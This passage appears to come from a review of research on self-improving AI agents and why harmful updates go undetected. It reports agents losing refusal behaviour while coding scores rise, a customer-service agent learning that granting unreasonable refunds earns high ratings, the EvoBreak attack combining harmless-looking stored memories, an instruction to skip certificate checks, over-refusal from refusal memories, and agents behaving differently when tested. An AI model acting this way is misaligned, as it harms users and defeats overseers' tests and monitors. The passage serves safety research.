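| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

Testing every pair of updates would also miss some failures. In 716 sets of three updates, each update was safe alone and in every pair, but 18 of the sets failed when all three updates were active.

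These numbers show that combined failures occur, but they don't measure how common such failures are in deployed agents, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not set out to estimate. Every AgentDojo pair included the same tool, and every request was a variant of one refund calculation, so the 22 AgentDojo failures are far from independent.

In a chain, each candidate runs on top of all the changes accepted before it, which gives some protection that this experiment leaves out. But an agent can contain two changes that no test task uses together. Suppose the agent in the running example accepts an edit that keeps backup copies in a temporary folder. Sixty changes later, it accepts one that empties temporary folders to save space. The test of the second edit ran with the first in place, but none of its 50 tasks needed a backup, so nobody will know the backups are gone until a user asks for one.

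The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. If an agent has 20 items of memory, 20 prompts or skills and 20 tools, there are 9,200 ways to combine one item from each of two or three of these groups. One new tool adds another 440.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a map of items that might interact. After each update, it proposes new combinations near the changed item, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. When every item in a combination is involved in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

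The monitor checked between 20 and 34 percent of actions and stopped 40 of the 43 failures. Checking every action stopped 42 but added 80 to 140 seconds per task, compared with 20 to 33 seconds for the monitor. Re-testing the whole harness after each update stopped 31, because a test can reveal only the interactions that its tasks cause.

However, the monitor checked actions against the same safety criterion that the researchers used to count failures. The results are good evidence that it checks at the right moments, but they don't show that it would detect a harm nobody had defined in advance.

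Pu and colleagues describe EvoBreak, an attack that combines stored experiences, each of which looks harmless, to make an agent respond harmfully in later sessions.

### Losses on what nobody measures

An agent can become less safe while its score rises if the acceptance test measures only how well it codes. Shao and colleagues found this unintended effect in two coding systems. One agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. The other system rearranged the steps of its workflow over 20 rounds to improve its coding score. The researchers tested both with requests for harmful code before and after the changes.

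| System and measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with stored strategies: attacks that succeed | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged workflow: attacks that succeed | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One agent's new workflow, which produced three answers and chose one, looked harmless, but the choosing step could favor the more detailed answer even when the detail was what made a malicious program work. The remedy was to add a safety reminder to that step. The remedy for the other agent was an instruction to treat stored strategies as references instead of rules. Neither remedy restored the original level of safety.

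Detecting these losses took only one run of an existing safety test before the changes and one after, but neither improvement process included that test.

How often to run such a test depends on whether the loss is gradual or sudden. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent that learned from ratings was stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe, so a good result at round 50 did not predict the drop. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

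A change that improves an agent's safety score can make the agent worse in other ways. Pu and colleagues summarize experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which memories of carrying out harmless tasks made agents more likely to act unsafely. Memories of refusing requests reduced the unsafe actions but also made the agents refuse more legitimate requests. This would look like an improvement on a test that counts only unsafe actions.

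Comparing an agent before and after many changes also does not show whether the changes caused a particular failure, since results vary between runs. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a self-modifying personal assistant alongside a copy that never changed. The first assistant could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools as it worked through ordinary tasks. The researchers then switched off further changes and gave both assistants new tasks that tested, for example, whether they protected private information and asked for permission. A judge model assessed whether an earlier change had led to each failure.

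In one illustration, feedback on an early task leads the assistant to adopt a rule that is useful for that task. Later, the rule leads it to share access information that the recipient doesn't need, while an unchanged copy of the assistant withholds it.

The experiments used three recent models. In all but one comparison, the modified assistants completed more of the later tasks than the unchanged ones, but in every comparison they had safety failures that the judge traced to their own changes. The unchanged assistants stayed safe on these tasks, largely because an automated search had revised each task up to five times to find versions that the modified assistant would fail and the unchanged one would pass. Such a search can show that failures exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. Das and colleagues also report that the difference is visible in the assistants' written reasoning,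 and that a monitor reading it can reduce unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

Measuring a loss can also lead to its repair. Pu and colleagues report that, in the Hyperagents experiment, the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks remained after the system improved itself on a clean benchmark but disappeared when it did so on a benchmark that penalized the vulnerability.

### Changes that end later progress

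Some changes raise the score but make the system worse at finding its next improvement. Suppose the agent in the running example stops writing notes on why its attempts fail. This saves time, and the agent solves one more task in 50. The improvement is real, so the change should pass the test. But the agent then has less to learn from in later rounds, so it finds good edits less often. Under the definition used so far, accepting the change is not a false acceptance, because the change improves the agent's performance on its tasks. It would be one if the objective also included what the agent achieves later.

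Cai and colleagues prove that measurements taken at the first step can't guarantee later progress. In their example, there are four equally likely tasks, and the agent initially solves one. Its first edit raises this to two, and then there are two possible cases. In one, the next edit raises the number to three. In the other, no later edit changes it.

The initial agent, the first edit, the test results and the improved agent are identical in both cases. Only the effect of the second edit differs, so even a perfect test of the first edit can't distinguish the two cases. The example doesn't show that the first edit did any damage, since the agent's only alternative was an edit with no effect.

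Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. This is a reason to expect a coding agent's benchmark score to be a good guide to its potential for self-improvement. But the later Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses a mismatch between the two, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). When it chooses which agent to develop further, it considers the performance of each agent and all its descendants (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026), so a lower-scoring agent with successful descendants can be a better choice than the current leader.

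*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But a real system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already produced and tested. Suppose the descendants of two versions of the agent in the running example differ in average score by two tasks out of 50. Even if noise in the scores were the only source of variation, the system would need about 18 descendants of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That means producing 36 agents and doing 1,800 task runs. Real differences among descendants of the same version would raise these numbers.

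A direct way to compare old and new improvement procedures is to start them from the same state, give them equal budgets, and see which finds better improvements. Few studies come close. Pu and colleagues point to Hyperagents, which compared an editable improvement procedure with a fixed one, and Evo², which compared trained and untrained versions of the model that proposes edits. The SICA study did not include a fixed procedure for comparison, so SICA's higher coding score doesn't show whether it also became better at improving itself.

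A system can also lose the variety its search depends on. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a model became more accurate on a single attempt, while its answers became less diverse and transferred less well to other problems. A loop that drafts several candidates and keeps the best would then have less variety to choose from, even though the average draft was better.

An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's is the best protection, because every agent in it keeps some chance of becoming a parent. If a version from before the dead end has a 2 percent chance of selection in each round, the search returns to it after 50 rounds on average, so the dead end delays progress but doesn't have to stop it.

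### Undetectable in principle, or undetected at present cost

A bad change is undetectable in principle only if every possible observation would have the same probability without it. The deletion that happens once in 10,000 tasks can be detected, though it takes about 30,000 ordinary trials, or 30 with well-chosen folders. In Cai and colleagues' example, the two cases are indistinguishable after the first edit, but trying the second edit distinguishes them immediately.

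What a team can detect later depends partly on what it keeps. If it saves only the latest version and records only coding scores, it can't find out whether an earlier version was more careful with private data. If it has also stored the earlier version, it can check by running both on the same tasks, which takes some computing time. The stored version has to include the model and tools as well as the instructions, so the comparison may become impossible if a supplier withdraws the model.

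New tests can expose harms that nobody had thought of when the system accepted a change. A team can also run them on old versions to find out when a loss began and which change to examine. Better tests also miss fewer changes. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small but effective sets of tests. For one coding agent, its tests rejected 59.9 percent of revisions that changed the agent's behavior, compared with 25.3 percent for the project's existing tests. They also rejected 4.0 percent of revisions that left the behavior unchanged. They still missed about 40 percent of the behavior changes, though not every such change is harmful.

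Delayed outcomes reveal harm that at first looked like success, such as a missing backup or a security hole that someone exploits months later. The team can use these outcomes only if it has a record of which version did the work. By the time the harm appears, later changes may depend on the error.

Later tests cannot measure some outcomes, such as how another version would have treated a customer who has already been served. A system may also behave differently when it detects a test, so passing may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

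The unrepaired share u therefore depends on the errors themselves, on what a team stores, and on what it is willing to spend. But stored versions and delayed outcomes help little against a failure that ruins the system the first time it happens. The team has to find that failure before release, in a setting where it does no lasting harm. Even 30,000 trials there without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of just under 1 in 10,000.
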